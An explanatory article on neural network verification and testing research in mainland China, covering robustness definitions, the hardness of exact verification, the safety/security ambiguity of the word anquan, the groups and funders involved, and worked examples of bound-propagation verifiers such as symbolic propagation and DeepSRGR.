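# Neural network verification and testing research in China and its ties to AI safety

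## Verification, testing, certification and the two senses of AI safety

Neural network verification uses computation to prove how a neural network behaves on every input in a stated set. Neural network testing has the more modest aim of finding inputs on which a network fails. Since about 2017, researchers in mainland China have developed methods for both, at universities and at institutes such as the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (ISCAS) in Beijing. Over the same period, debate has grown in China and abroad about catastrophic risks from the most capable AI systems. Both this research and this debate are called AI safety, and the Chinese term also covers much else.

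### Neural networks and adversarial examples

A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and passes the results through a simple function. A very common choice is ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output of one layer is the input of the next. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. A training procedure sets the weights.

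*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example of a network small enough to understand from its weights. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three ReLU neurons, which compute max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂). The output adds the first two and subtracts the third. Since the second minus the third always equals x₂, the output is max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs. Bollig then keeps the structure but changes the weights to numbers such as 0.33 and 1.13. The new network turns (3, 2) into 3.049 and (4, 9) into 9.026, and the function it computes is no longer clear. A trained network resembles this second network, but has millions of weights or far more.

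This makes it hard to define "correct". A full specification for an image classifier that recognises animals would have to state mathematically which arrays of pixels show a dog, and Bollig points out that anyone who had such a statement would probably not need the network. Robustness is easier to specify because it requires only that small changes to a picture not change the answer, whatever the picture shows.

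Adversarial examples also gave researchers a practical reason to study robustness. These are inputs changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a neural network gives a wrong answer. Szegedy and colleagues discovered that networks are vulnerable to them, and Goodfellow and colleagues then introduced a systematic way of producing them. Robustness has since become the most discussed property in neural network verification, according to the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* by Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022).

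The usual formal version is local robustness. For a given input x and a distance ε, it requires that

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, class(x′) = class(x).

The double bars denote a distance. Verification papers often use the largest change to any single number in the input, so that every pixel of an image may change but none by more than ε. If ε is tiny, satisfying the property is little evidence of real robustness, and if it is large, the altered picture may really show something else, in which case a different answer is reasonable. The property also doesn't require the original answer to be right, so a network that takes a certain cat for a dog can be perfectly robust at that picture. An attacker, fog or a noisy sensor may all produce the same x′, and Meng and colleagues note that formal analysis treats these cases alike.

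### What verification, certification and testing can conclude

A verifier tries to determine whether a neural network has a given property for every input in a set. If it succeeds, it produces either a proof or a counterexample. The set is usually far too large to check one input at a time. For example, a greyscale image in MNIST, a widely used dataset of handwritten digits, measures 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in total. If each pixel can stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ variants, or roughly 10³⁷⁴. Verifiers cover all of them at once by analysing the network's arithmetic.

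Certification gives a radius around an input within which the network's prediction provably cannot change. A verifier can find such a radius by running repeatedly with different values of ε. The radius is a lower limit, since the prediction may well stay the same further out, where the method has not proved it. Some certification methods use random sampling, so their guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. Many authors use "verify" and "certify" interchangeably, so it helps to check whether a method takes ε as given or returns it as a result.

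Testing means running the network on chosen inputs and looking for wrong answers. One failure within distance ε refutes local robustness as conclusively as a verifier's counterexample does, but no number of passed tests proves anything about untested inputs. Sälzer and Lange (2022) likewise state in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that neither testing nor adversarial attack and defence can guarantee the absence of errors. Testing requires little more than the ability to run the network, so network size is much less of an obstacle than it is for verification.

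Two terms describe how far one can rely on a verifier. A sound verifier never calls a false property proved. A complete verifier always reaches an answer, given enough time. (Meng and colleagues define completeness as the absence of false alarms, which amounts to counting an undecided case as a rejection.)

Bollig's small network shows how a method can be sound but incomplete. Suppose x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, and the claim is that the output always stays below 0.7. The claim is true, because the output is the larger of the two inputs, which never exceeds 0.6. A quick method might calculate a range for each neuron separately. The first neuron is at most 0.5, the second is at most 0.3, and the third is always 0, so the method finds that the output is at most 0.8. That limit is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the first neuron reaches 0.5 only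 when x₂ is 0.1, while the second reaches 0.3 only when x₂ is 0.3. In a deep network, such overestimates build up from layer to layer.

According to Meng and colleagues, many early verifiers were sound and complete but might not finish in a reasonable time, while later ones commonly give up completeness to handle larger networks. Soundness is usually proved only for exact real numbers, but computers round, and Meng and colleagues found only a few papers that accounted for this.

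### Why exact verification of ReLU networks is hard

The trade-off comes from the ReLU function. Each ReLU neuron is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming, a standard technique, can quickly determine whether any input in the set breaks the property. But n neurons have 2ⁿ combinations of states, which is 16 for four neurons and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred.

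No known algorithm avoids this growth in every case, and complexity theory gives a strong reason to doubt that one exists. The problem is NP-complete, meaning a correct "yes" answer is quick to check and every other problem with this feature can be translated into it. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Katz and colleagues stated the result for ReLU networks in 2017. Sälzer and Lange later found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them.

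For the first half, they show that guessing whether each neuron is on or off is enough, since a linear program can then check the rest. Katz and colleagues had guessed the offending input itself, without showing that such an input can always be written in a reasonable number of digits.

The second half is a translation from 3SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three variables (or their negations) to be true. In the simplest version, each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1. Two ReLU neurons per variable compute the input's distance from 1/2, which reaches its maximum of 1/2 only when the input is exactly 0 or 1. Another neuron for each clause gives 0 if the clause is satisfied and 1 if it is not. The network's output is the sum of the distances minus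 the sum of the clause neurons. It can reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is satisfied, so a fast way to tell whether the network can output n/2 would also solve 3SAT quickly. A single hidden layer is enough. The question also has the same form as a local robustness query, because the allowed inputs are the points within ε = 1/2 of the centre of the box.

Strictly speaking, the NP-complete task is deciding whether a counterexample exists. Proving robustness is the complementary task of showing that none exists. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once, but no equally short check is known for proofs of robustness in general.

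*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification remains NP-complete even for ReLU networks only four neurons wide, provided that they can be deep. Sälzer and Lange show that fixing a limit on the total number of ReLU neurons makes the problem tractable, but useful networks exceed any small limit. All these results concern the worst case, so tools can still do well on many particular networks, and much of the research consists of building such tools.

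### Anquan: one word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English has a word for each, but *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) finds that technical and policy writers often mix the two. The paper assigns unintentional failures to safety and deliberate attacks to security.

*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026), a proposal from Wuhan University, uses a self-driving car to illustrate the problem with using one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The car's developers argue that the system has a safeguard for every hazard they have identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on a software update and changes a threshold in the car's perception system, so a security failure invalidates the safety argument. Zhao argues that if the review documents describe everything as an *anquan* problem, reviewers may only recheck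 the list of hazards and never request an analysis of possible attackers. Zhao proposes using *anbao* (安保) for security in technical writing, while leaving the official names of laws and standards unchanged.

Research on robustness spans both safety and security. Zhao's comparison of the two fields lists adversarial examples among the sources of security risk, and environmental disturbances and performance limits among the sources of safety risk. Local robustness covers both kinds of risk, so the same proof may count as safety research in one paper and as security research in another.

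Official documents can use *anquan* broadly. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, produced the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the government issued at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The framework's list of *anquan* risks includes the weak robustness of deep neural networks, unlawful output, poisoned training data, cuts in chip supply, automated cyberattacks and AI that escapes human control. An appendix covers "trustworthy AI", the umbrella term in Chinese policy for AI that is reliable, explainable, fair and protective of data.

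Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security". DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper uses "AI security" in its title and headings, whereas the English title of TC260's framework uses "AI safety". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, writes "safety/security" wherever the meaning is uncertain. He gives the example of China's first regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which required "safety/security evaluations" to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or infringed on citizens' rights. "AI safety research" in a Chinese source may therefore mean content control, cyber defence, reliability or the prevention of catastrophe, and readers can tell which only from the context.

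### Frontier AI safety

Frontier AI safety is work on severe risks from the most capable general AI systems, such as misuse and loss of human control. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, prepared for its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, defined "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so the frontier moves as models improve. Its companion document, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), named misuse, loss of control and societal harms as the main risks.

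AI companies' own safety policies cover a narrower range of risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body, describes such policies as best suited to risks where the model adds to what existing tools already make possible, there is a credible path to extreme harm, and the damage could be large in scale and perhaps irreversible.

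A network that reads handwritten digits is far from meeting this description. The properties to be verified also differ in kind. Local robustness can be written in one line of mathematics, but nobody has a comparable formula for "this model will not help anyone build a biological weapon", and a verifier needs one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a similar gap in risk management, where most AI-specific standards predate frontier systems and address narrow ones.

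The two fields still overlap, and the amount of safety research one finds depends on where one draws the boundary. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that follows the Chinese debate, counted Chinese papers on frontier safety for *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). It included work on the robustness of frontier systems to adversarial attack but left out papers on smaller models, and acknowledged that this excluded many papers relevant to safety. The count therefore leaves out robustness proofs for small image classifiers, even though robustness is one of the topics it covers.

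It is therefore unclear whether Chinese research on verification and testing informs the Chinese debate on frontier risks. Both use the terms *anquan* and "robustness", so shared vocabulary does not settle the question. Stronger evidence would be a verification method that gives useful results on a large general-purpose model, researchers who work on both subjects, or a frontier safety policy that relies on a result from the verification literature.

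## How the research grew in China

After 2017, three research communities in mainland China took up neural network verification and testing, each starting from its existing methods. Formal methods researchers, who prove mathematically that programs are correct, worked on verification. Software engineering researchers adapted their testing methods to neural networks. Machine learning researchers studied adversarial examples and how to train networks to withstand them. Some groups belong to more than one community. Companies and security laboratories have also contributed.

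The formal methods committee of the China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society for computing, produced a detailed account of the early years, *人工智能系统的形式化验证技术研究进展与趋势*, by Bu, Chen and colleagues. It reviews research on the formal verification of AI systems, mainly from 2017 to 2020. Its 18 authors worked at eight institutions in mainland China and four British universities, and often assessed their own work.

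### Three starting points from abroad

Much of the early Chinese work built on three tools that researchers abroad presented in 2017. Two, DLV and Reluplex, appeared at that year's Computer Aided Verification conference (CAV). Both rely on SMT solving, in which a program searches for values that satisfy logical and arithmetic conditions. DLV, by Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, searches the neighbourhood of an input for adversarial examples, one layer at a time. Bu and colleagues report that it could handle classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, gives exact answers for ReLU networks but is slow, which left plenty of room for faster methods. *Robustness Certification Research on Deep Learning Models*, a Chinese-language survey by Ji, Du and colleagues, reports that Reluplex took at least several hours to check a single input on a network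 of about 100 neurons.

The third tool, DeepXplore, by Pei and colleagues, applied ideas from software testing. It looks for inputs on which several networks disagree, while trying to activate as many neurons as possible. The share of neurons activated was the first coverage criterion for neural networks, meaning a measure of how much of a network's internal behaviour a set of tests exercises. Other researchers soon proposed different criteria.

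### Formal methods groups

Formal methods researchers could not simply reuse their old techniques. Bu and colleagues explain that conventional programs have an explicit logical structure, whereas a neural network consists of connections whose weights come from training. Abstract interpretation was one technique that did transfer. Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed it in the 1970s to analyse programs without running them. It follows a simpler set that is certain to contain all the possible values, instead of following each value through the program. Chen, Fan and colleagues, specialists in the technique at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha, later surveyed it in *Research Progress on Abstract Interpretation and Its Application* (2023).

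One of the first verification papers from Chinese institutions, *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019), drew on NUDT's expertise. Yang, Liu and colleagues at ISCAS, NUDT and the University of Liverpool made a method that a group at ETH Zurich had already applied to neural networks more precise. They also gave Reluplex the resulting limits on neuron values, which cut its total running time on 25 robustness questions from 9.16 hours to 1.41.

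East China Normal University (ECNU) in Shanghai was another early centre. Bu and colleagues credit He Jifeng, a computer scientist there and a senior figure in Chinese formal methods, with first proposing the concept of trustworthy AI at a scientific meeting in 2017. In a 2019 speech, he listed five key problems: side effects, misread rewards, shifts in the data, safe exploration and scalable oversight. These are the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley that became a founding text of AI safety research. Bu and colleagues also describe verification work of his that had a much narrower aim. With researchers at three other universities, he recast robustness verification as an optimisation problem and tried the method on handwritten digits and German traffic signs.

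Zhang Min at ECNU and Song Fu at ShanghaiTech University found a way to speed up existing verifiers by checking the most likely wrong answers first. Song also worked with NUDT on how to state what a network should do. In *Verifying ReLU Neural Networks from a Model Checking Perspective*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2020) devised a logical language for this that can express local robustness and several other properties.

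At Peking University's School of Mathematical Sciences, Sun Meng's group works on both proof and testing. Two of his students wrote doctoral theses in the field. *深度学习系统的覆盖测试与全局验证* (Sun, 2023) is about coverage testing and global verification, and *Verification Based Trustworthiness Assurance for Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, 2024) is about making verification faster and more precise. The community is fairly close-knit. In his acknowledgements, Xue thanks researchers from ISCAS, ECNU and NUDT, among others, for advice at seminars and conferences.

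Around 2020, Bu and colleagues wrote that there was less verification research in China than abroad, that it lacked original results, and that most of it made foreign methods somewhat faster or more precise. They begin the same comparison by calling Chinese work on verification, testing and modelling internationally leading, but their criticism deserves more weight because it is more specific and concerns their own speciality. Some later work fits the same pattern. In *Incremental Verification for Neural Network*, ISCAS researchers Liu, Chi and colleagues (2025) extended Reluplex's approach to check whether a property still holds after a network is modified.

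### Software engineering groups

Testing methods transferred more easily. Bu and colleagues describe how software engineers applied well-known techniques, such as comparing several programs' answers to the same input, to neural networks. In 2018, Ma Lei, then at the Harbin Institute of Technology, led some of the first such papers with a Chinese affiliation, with co-authors abroad. DeepGauge proposed finer coverage criteria than DeepXplore's. DeepMutation adapted mutation testing, which judges tests by whether they detect small changes deliberately made to a program or network.

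Several universities then took up different parts of the problem:

- **Nanjing University** worked on mutation testing and on choosing which test inputs to use first. Another team there questioned whether coverage criteria suit neural networks at all.
- **Tianjin University** tested the software libraries that developers use to build networks.
- **Peking University** tested machine translation and studied the difficulties that deep-learning developers face.
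- **Zhejiang University** searched for inputs that reveal discrimination.
- **Tsinghua University's School of Software** generated adversarial examples by fuzzing, which means altering inputs automatically and repeatedly, and adapted its tools to face recognition at WeBank, an online bank.

Some projects combined testing with proof, or brought together researchers from the mainland and Hong Kong. For example, a team from Peking University, NUDT and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used abstract interpretation to find numerical bugs in the code that defines a network.

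Bu and colleagues placed Chinese testing research at the international forefront and rated it far above Chinese verification research. Most of them were verification researchers, so they had little reason to favor testing. The gap probably arose because testing groups could apply what they knew almost immediately, while verification groups first had to find techniques that worked on networks of useful size.

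Nanjing has remained a centre of testing research. Gao, Feng and their four co-authors on *Adaptive Test Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) all worked at the city's State Key Laboratory for Novel Software Technology. *Survey on Test Case Generation Methods for Intelligence Software Systems* (2026), by Ji, Feng and colleagues, came from the same laboratory and covers 80 papers on systems that process images, text, speech and other data.

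### Machine learning groups

Machine learning researchers started with attacks. According to Bu and colleagues, most Chinese work on adversarial attacks dates from 2018 or later, and at the time of their review few papers were by Chinese teams alone. In 2018, Zhu Jun's group at Tsinghua University published an attack that uses momentum, carrying over part of each step's direction into the next. This makes the adversarial examples more likely to fool networks whose internals the attacker can't see. The same year, JD.com's AI research institute worked with the University of California, Los Angeles and IBM on attacks that need only a network's final answer.

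In a survey mainly from Zhejiang University, Ji, Du and colleagues present certification as a way out of an arms race in which stronger attacks keep defeating defences. Certified training goes further by adjusting the network during training so that its robustness is easier to prove. MACER (2020), an early example with a Chinese affiliation, from Peking University and partners abroad, trains a network to enlarge its certified radius.

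The communities did not always draw on each other's work. Ji, Du and colleagues' table of 30 typical certification methods includes DLV, Reluplex and the ETH Zurich tools, but not the method Yang and colleagues had developed at ISCAS and NUDT.

### Who paid for the research

Funding notes show where some of the money came from. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is the country's main funder of basic research, and the National Key R&D Program supports larger projects that serve national priorities.

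| Paper | Main institutions | Funders |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Song and colleagues (2020) | NUDT, ShanghaiTech | NSFC; National Key R&D Program; State Key Laboratory of High Performance Computing |
| Ji, Du and colleagues | Zhejiang University, Fudan University, Huawei, University of Illinois | NSFC; National Key R&D Program; Zhejiang province; central government fund for universities |
| Liu, Chi and colleagues (2025) | ISCAS, University of Liverpool | Chinese Academy of Sciences programme for young teams; ISCAS |
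| Ji, Feng and colleagues (2026) | Nanjing University | NSFC |

The NSFC supported three of these four papers, and the National Key R&D Program supported two. Four papers are too few to estimate each funder's share. Calls for proposals are a better source for what the funders hoped to achieve than grant numbers, which do not indicate it.

The NSFC runs a major research programme on "explainable and generalizable" AI methods. In its 2022 call, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南*, it listed poor robustness to adversarial examples among the faults of deep learning and promised to open up deep learning's "black box" algorithms. The 2026 call, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南*, still listed poor robustness among the basic problems.

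Even so, the programme's three core questions in both 2023 and 2025 concerned the theory of deep learning, new methods that combine rules with learning, and applications in science, rather than verification. The 2023 priorities, in NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the “Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects”* (2023), emphasised applications in medicine, biology, physics, materials science and mathematics. The 2025 call, NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program*, added large generative models and brain-inspired AI. A verification group could cite the programme's concern with robustness in a funding application, but it had to compete with many other kinds of research.

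A separate NSFC programme on data science and AI made safety a more explicit aim. NSFC's *“数据科学与人工智能前沿探索”专项项目申请指南* (2024) lists incomplete rules for governance and safety among the challenges facing Chinese AI, and one of its goals is a "reliable and controllable" framework for both. The Chinese word translated here as "safety", *anquan*, also covers security.

The government also funded AI on a much larger scale through its "New Generation AI" project. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南* (2022) budgeted 472 million yuan, roughly 70 million US dollars, for 16 research tasks. One task was to study legislation for trustworthy AI.

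### How venue rankings reward publication abroad

The CCF sorts international conferences and journals into classes A, B and C, and many Chinese universities use the list when deciding whom to graduate, hire or promote. Class A includes leading conferences for all three communities: CAV for verification, the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) for testing, and NeurIPS and ICML for machine learning. These conferences publish in English and usually meet outside China, so researchers who want a class A paper must write for reviewers abroad. Gao and colleagues, for example, published their test-selection paper at ICSE, although they all worked in one Nanjing laboratory.

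Doctoral students also publish at smaller international conferences. Xue's thesis lists seven published or accepted papers, six of them in English, including papers for conferences in Iran, Australia, Cyprus and Thailand. As a result, foreign researchers can read much of the Chinese work without a translation.

Chinese-language publications also count, because the CCF ranks Chinese journals too. The *Journal of Computer Research and Development*, which published the abstract interpretation survey by Chen and colleagues, advertises that it is in class A of that list.

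The *Journal of Software*, which ISCAS publishes in Chinese with English abstracts, has been especially important for this field. It prints long surveys that give Chinese readers an overview of mostly English-language research. Wang, Yan and colleagues surveyed the testing of deep neural networks there in 2020. *自动驾驶智能系统测试研究综述* (Zhu et al., 2021) covered the testing of self-driving systems, and the 2026 survey by Ji, Feng and colleagues runs to 40 pages. The journal also publishes new results, such as the 2025 ISCAS paper on modified networks, in a special issue on formal methods. Publication can be slow. Ji, Feng and colleagues submitted their survey in November 2023, and it reached print in January 2026.

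### Growth in numbers

Surveys show rapid growth worldwide, particularly in testing. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs* (2019) identified 37 papers published between 2007 and January 2019, 20 of them in 2018. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) used a broader search and found 144 papers by June 2019. Keyword searches and citation tracking found the first 109, and another 35 were added after the cited researchers were asked for comments. The two surveys' cut-off dates were only months apart, so the difference in their totals mostly reflects how they defined and searched for relevant work.

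In the same surveys, more testing papers come from software engineering than from AI. *Machine Learning Testing* found 38.2% of its papers in software engineering venues and 19.4% in AI venues. *Test Optimization in DNN Testing*, a later survey by Hu, Guo and colleagues, collected 90 papers on testing networks with little manual labelling, 43 from software engineering and 32 from machine learning. For verification, Meng and colleagues' 2022 survey covers 39 works on robustness. They started from earlier surveys and added papers that those surveys cited or compared, so the total can't measure the field's growth.

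None of these totals separates Chinese papers from the rest. The nearest figure comes from *Systematic Mapping Study on the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2021), which covers the development and management of AI models in general. Of its 405 papers, collected in the first half of 2020, 5.9% had a first author at an institution in China, compared with 49.4% for the United States. That figure could understate China's part in verification and testing, because it counts only first authors and because collection ended just as much of the Chinese work was beginning to appear.

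## Proving robustness by propagating bounds

Bound propagation is central to verification research at ISCAS. For a given set of inputs, it computes limits on every neuron's value, layer by layer. If the limits on the output rule out a wrong answer, the network is robust on the whole set. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the limits may be too loose. Since 2019, ISCAS researchers and their partners have worked on tightening these limits and using them for other tasks, such as repairing faulty networks.

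### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ between 1 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 1. It has two ReLU neurons and one output:

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = a − b.

Suppose the claim is that y never falls below −1. The simplest way to check it is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 1 and 4, and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 3. Neither can be negative, so ReLU leaves both unchanged. Interval arithmetic therefore puts y between 1 − 3 = −2 and 4 − 0 = 4. Since −2 is below −1, this method cannot prove the claim.

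The value −2 would require both a = 1 and b = 3, which is impossible because a is 1 only when x₁ is 1, and b is 3 only when x₁ is 3. Intervals do not record that a and b depend on the same inputs.

Carrying the formulas forward along with the numbers solves this problem. Both neurons are always on, so a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂. Subtracting gives y = 2x₂, which lies between 0 and 2. This proves the claim, and the limits are exact.

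### When a neuron may be on or off

Now let x₁ range from −1 to 1 instead. The sum z = x₁ + x₂ runs from −1 to 2, so the first neuron is on for some inputs and off for others. No single linear formula describes such an "uncertain" neuron, but straight lines can enclose it. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph over this range, (−1, 0) and (2, 2). Its slope is 2/3 and it reaches zero at z = −1, so

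a ≤ (2/3)(z + 1).

For any range from l to u that includes zero, the same construction gives the upper bound a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower bounds a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z always hold. The three lines form a triangle around the ReLU graph. Replacing a function with a simpler shape that contains it is called relaxation.

The triangle loses precision because it includes points that are not on the ReLU graph. The gap is widest at z = 0, where ReLU gives 0 but the upper line allows 2/3. The second neuron's input runs from −2 to 1, so its upper line is (1/3)(x₁ − x₂ + 2), which also allows 2/3 when the input is 0.

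When x₁ and x₂ are both zero, the real network gives a = 0, b = 0 and y = 0. The triangles also allow a = 0 with b = 2/3, which makes y = −2/3, the lowest value they permit. The true minimum is 0, because x₂ is never negative and so a is never smaller than b. The relaxation can therefore prove that y stays above −1, but not that it stays above −1/2, which is also true. In a deeper network, the weights of later layers can magnify this gap.

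Reaching −2/3 requires linear programming over all three sides of each triangle. DeepPoly, a method from ETH Zurich that much of the ISCAS work builds on, is faster. It keeps the upper line and just one of the two lower lines, then substitutes formulas backwards until only the inputs remain. To choose the lower line, it compares the areas that the lines enclose and keeps the smaller one. For the first neuron here, that means a ≥ z. The result is

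y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (1/3)(x₁ − x₂ + 2),

which can be as low as −4/3. The other lower line, a ≥ 0, encloses twice the area but gives a better limit, −1. Plain intervals happen to reach −1 as well. A line that looks best for one neuron can therefore be worse for the output.

### Symbolic propagation

Propagating intervals is a basic form of abstract interpretation, the program-analysis technique in which NUDT specialises. For each layer, the verifier computes a simple shape that is guaranteed to contain every output the layer can produce. If the last shape lies entirely within the allowed outputs, the property holds.

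The 2019 symbolic propagation paper by Yang and colleagues compares three kinds of shape on a toy layer. Its inputs are the four points (1, 0), (0, 2), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and its outputs are ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1).

| Shape | What it records | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | A separate interval for each value | 0 to 6 | 0 to 3 |
| Zonotope | Each value as a sum of terms that other values can share | 1 to 5 | 0 to 3 |
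| Polyhedron | Any linear inequalities between values | 1 to 5 | 0 to 2 |

Only the polyhedron gives the true limits on both outputs, but the time and memory polyhedra need for ReLU neurons can grow exponentially, which rules them out for large networks.

Symbolic propagation recovers much of the precision with less computation by using formulas, as in the worked example. The verifier carries a neuron's formula forward if the neuron is certainly on, records zero if it is certainly off, and introduces a new symbol with its own range if it is uncertain. The shapes and formulas work better together, because tighter limits settle more neurons as on or off, and each settled neuron has an exact formula.

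Yang and colleagues compared boxes and zonotopes in fully connected networks, in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. They proved that when the inputs form a box, boxes with symbols are at least as precise as zonotopes without them, and adding symbols to zonotopes brings no further gain. This is because an uncertain neuron destroys the relationships that a zonotope records, while the symbols preserve everything else just as well. Zonotopes help only with max pooling, a step in many image networks that keeps the largest of several values.

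For their experiments, the team trained seven fully connected networks on MNIST, the largest with 1,800 neurons. They also trained two convolutional networks, the usual design for images, with 12,412 and 89,572 neurons. One baseline was AI², the ETH Zurich tool that first applied abstract interpretation to neural networks. Its code was not available, so the team wrote their own version. The other baseline was Planet, a 2017 solver that uses linear programming to compute limits.

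On a network of 600 neurons, zonotopes narrowed the output bounds to 35.6% of the width that plain intervals gave. Symbolic propagation narrowed them to 3.3%, and Planet to 0.15%. On the 1,800-neuron network, zonotopes narrowed them to 41.8% and symbolic propagation to 5.5%, while Planet did not finish within an hour. These are averages over only three images, but a check of 1,000 images on the smallest network gave similar ratios.

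The team also measured how large a change, δ, each method could prove harmless. For one picture on the 600-neuron network, zonotopes reached 0.2 in 81 seconds, symbolic propagation reached 0.4 in 90 seconds, and Planet reached 0.6 in 1,297 seconds. Symbolic propagation therefore came closer to Planet's result than zonotopes did, and took only slightly longer than zonotopes. The values of δ look large because the test was easier than an ordinary local robustness test: only pixels already within δ of pure white could change, and they could only get brighter.

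Symbolic propagation settled far fewer neurons when the region was larger, and its advantage over zonotopes shrank. With δ at 0.1, it settled 1,773 of the 1,800 neurons in the largest fully connected network, compared with 770 for zonotopes. With δ at 0.6, it settled 263, compared with 200. Once most neurons are uncertain, there are few formulas left to carry forward.

These limits made Reluplex much faster because they settled some of the neurons. An exact solver has to consider both states of an uncertain neuron, but only one state of a settled one. Computing the limits took less than a second for each question.

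The next year, ISCAS researchers and partners in Guangzhou, Liverpool and Saarland put several kinds of verifier into one platform, *PRODeep* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020). Some of its algorithms solve constraints, some propagate shapes, and others treat robustness as an optimisation problem. Because the platform is modular, researchers can compare the algorithms on the same task or combine them.

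### Ruling out spurious regions

DeepSRGR, another ISCAS tool, combines DeepPoly with linear programming. When DeepPoly fails to prove a property, its enclosure contains points that would break the property. In *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) call these points a spurious region if no real input leads to any of them. DeepSRGR assumes that a counterexample exists and uses this assumption to tighten the limits until they contradict it or stop being useful.

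The paper gives a small example. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and two neurons compute y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2.5). The claim is that y₂ is always larger than y₁. The steps are as follows:

1. The second neuron is always on, so y₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 2.5. The first is uncertain, with an input between −2 and 2, so its upper line is 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Together they give y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5, which can be as low as −0.5. DeepPoly therefore cannot prove the claim.
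2. Suppose that the claim is false somewhere, so y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0. Then x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ −3. Linear programming shows that x₁ must lie between −1 and 0, x₂ between −1 and −2/3, and x₁ − x₂ between −1/3 and 1.
3. Over this narrower range, the upper line drops to 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.25. The second run of DeepPoly gives y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 2.25, which is never below 0.25. This contradicts the assumption, so the claim is true.

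For a classifier, DeepSRGR goes through these steps for each wrong class that DeepPoly could not exclude. The network's scores change continuously, so a wrong class cannot score higher than the right one unless the two tie somewhere. DeepSRGR therefore only has to show that no tie occurs. If it still has no proof after five rounds, it returns "unknown".

Yang and colleagues tested DeepSRGR on 50 MNIST images for each of four networks. For each network, they chose a radius that made the task hard. The networks below are listed by the number of hidden layers and the number of neurons in each layer.

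| Network | Radius | Proved by DeepPoly | Proved by DeepSRGR | Average time for DeepSRGR | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 0.037 | 14 | 35 | 13 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 6 × 100 | 0.026 | 19 | 31 | 28 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| 6 × 200 | 0.021 | 14 | 25 | 1.7 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 9 × 200 | 0.015 | 25 | 36 | 2.5 hours | 17.2 hours |

Overall, DeepSRGR proved 127 of the 200 cases and DeepPoly 72. In a separate test on three images, the largest radius DeepSRGR could prove was 35% to 38% larger than DeepPoly's on a network of 120 neurons, but only 10% to 12% larger on the 9 × 200 network. More rounds would have made little difference. DeepSRGR had failed to prove 15 images on the smallest network in the table. It proved two of them when allowed up to 20 rounds, and allowing 50 rounds added none.

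One reason may be that a smaller input range does not always produce a tighter enclosure. For an input between −2 and 3, DeepPoly uses the lower bound y ≥ z, which excludes the point z = 1, y = 0. For an input between −2 and 1, it switches to y ≥ 0, which includes that point again. The successive rounds may therefore not converge to a single answer.

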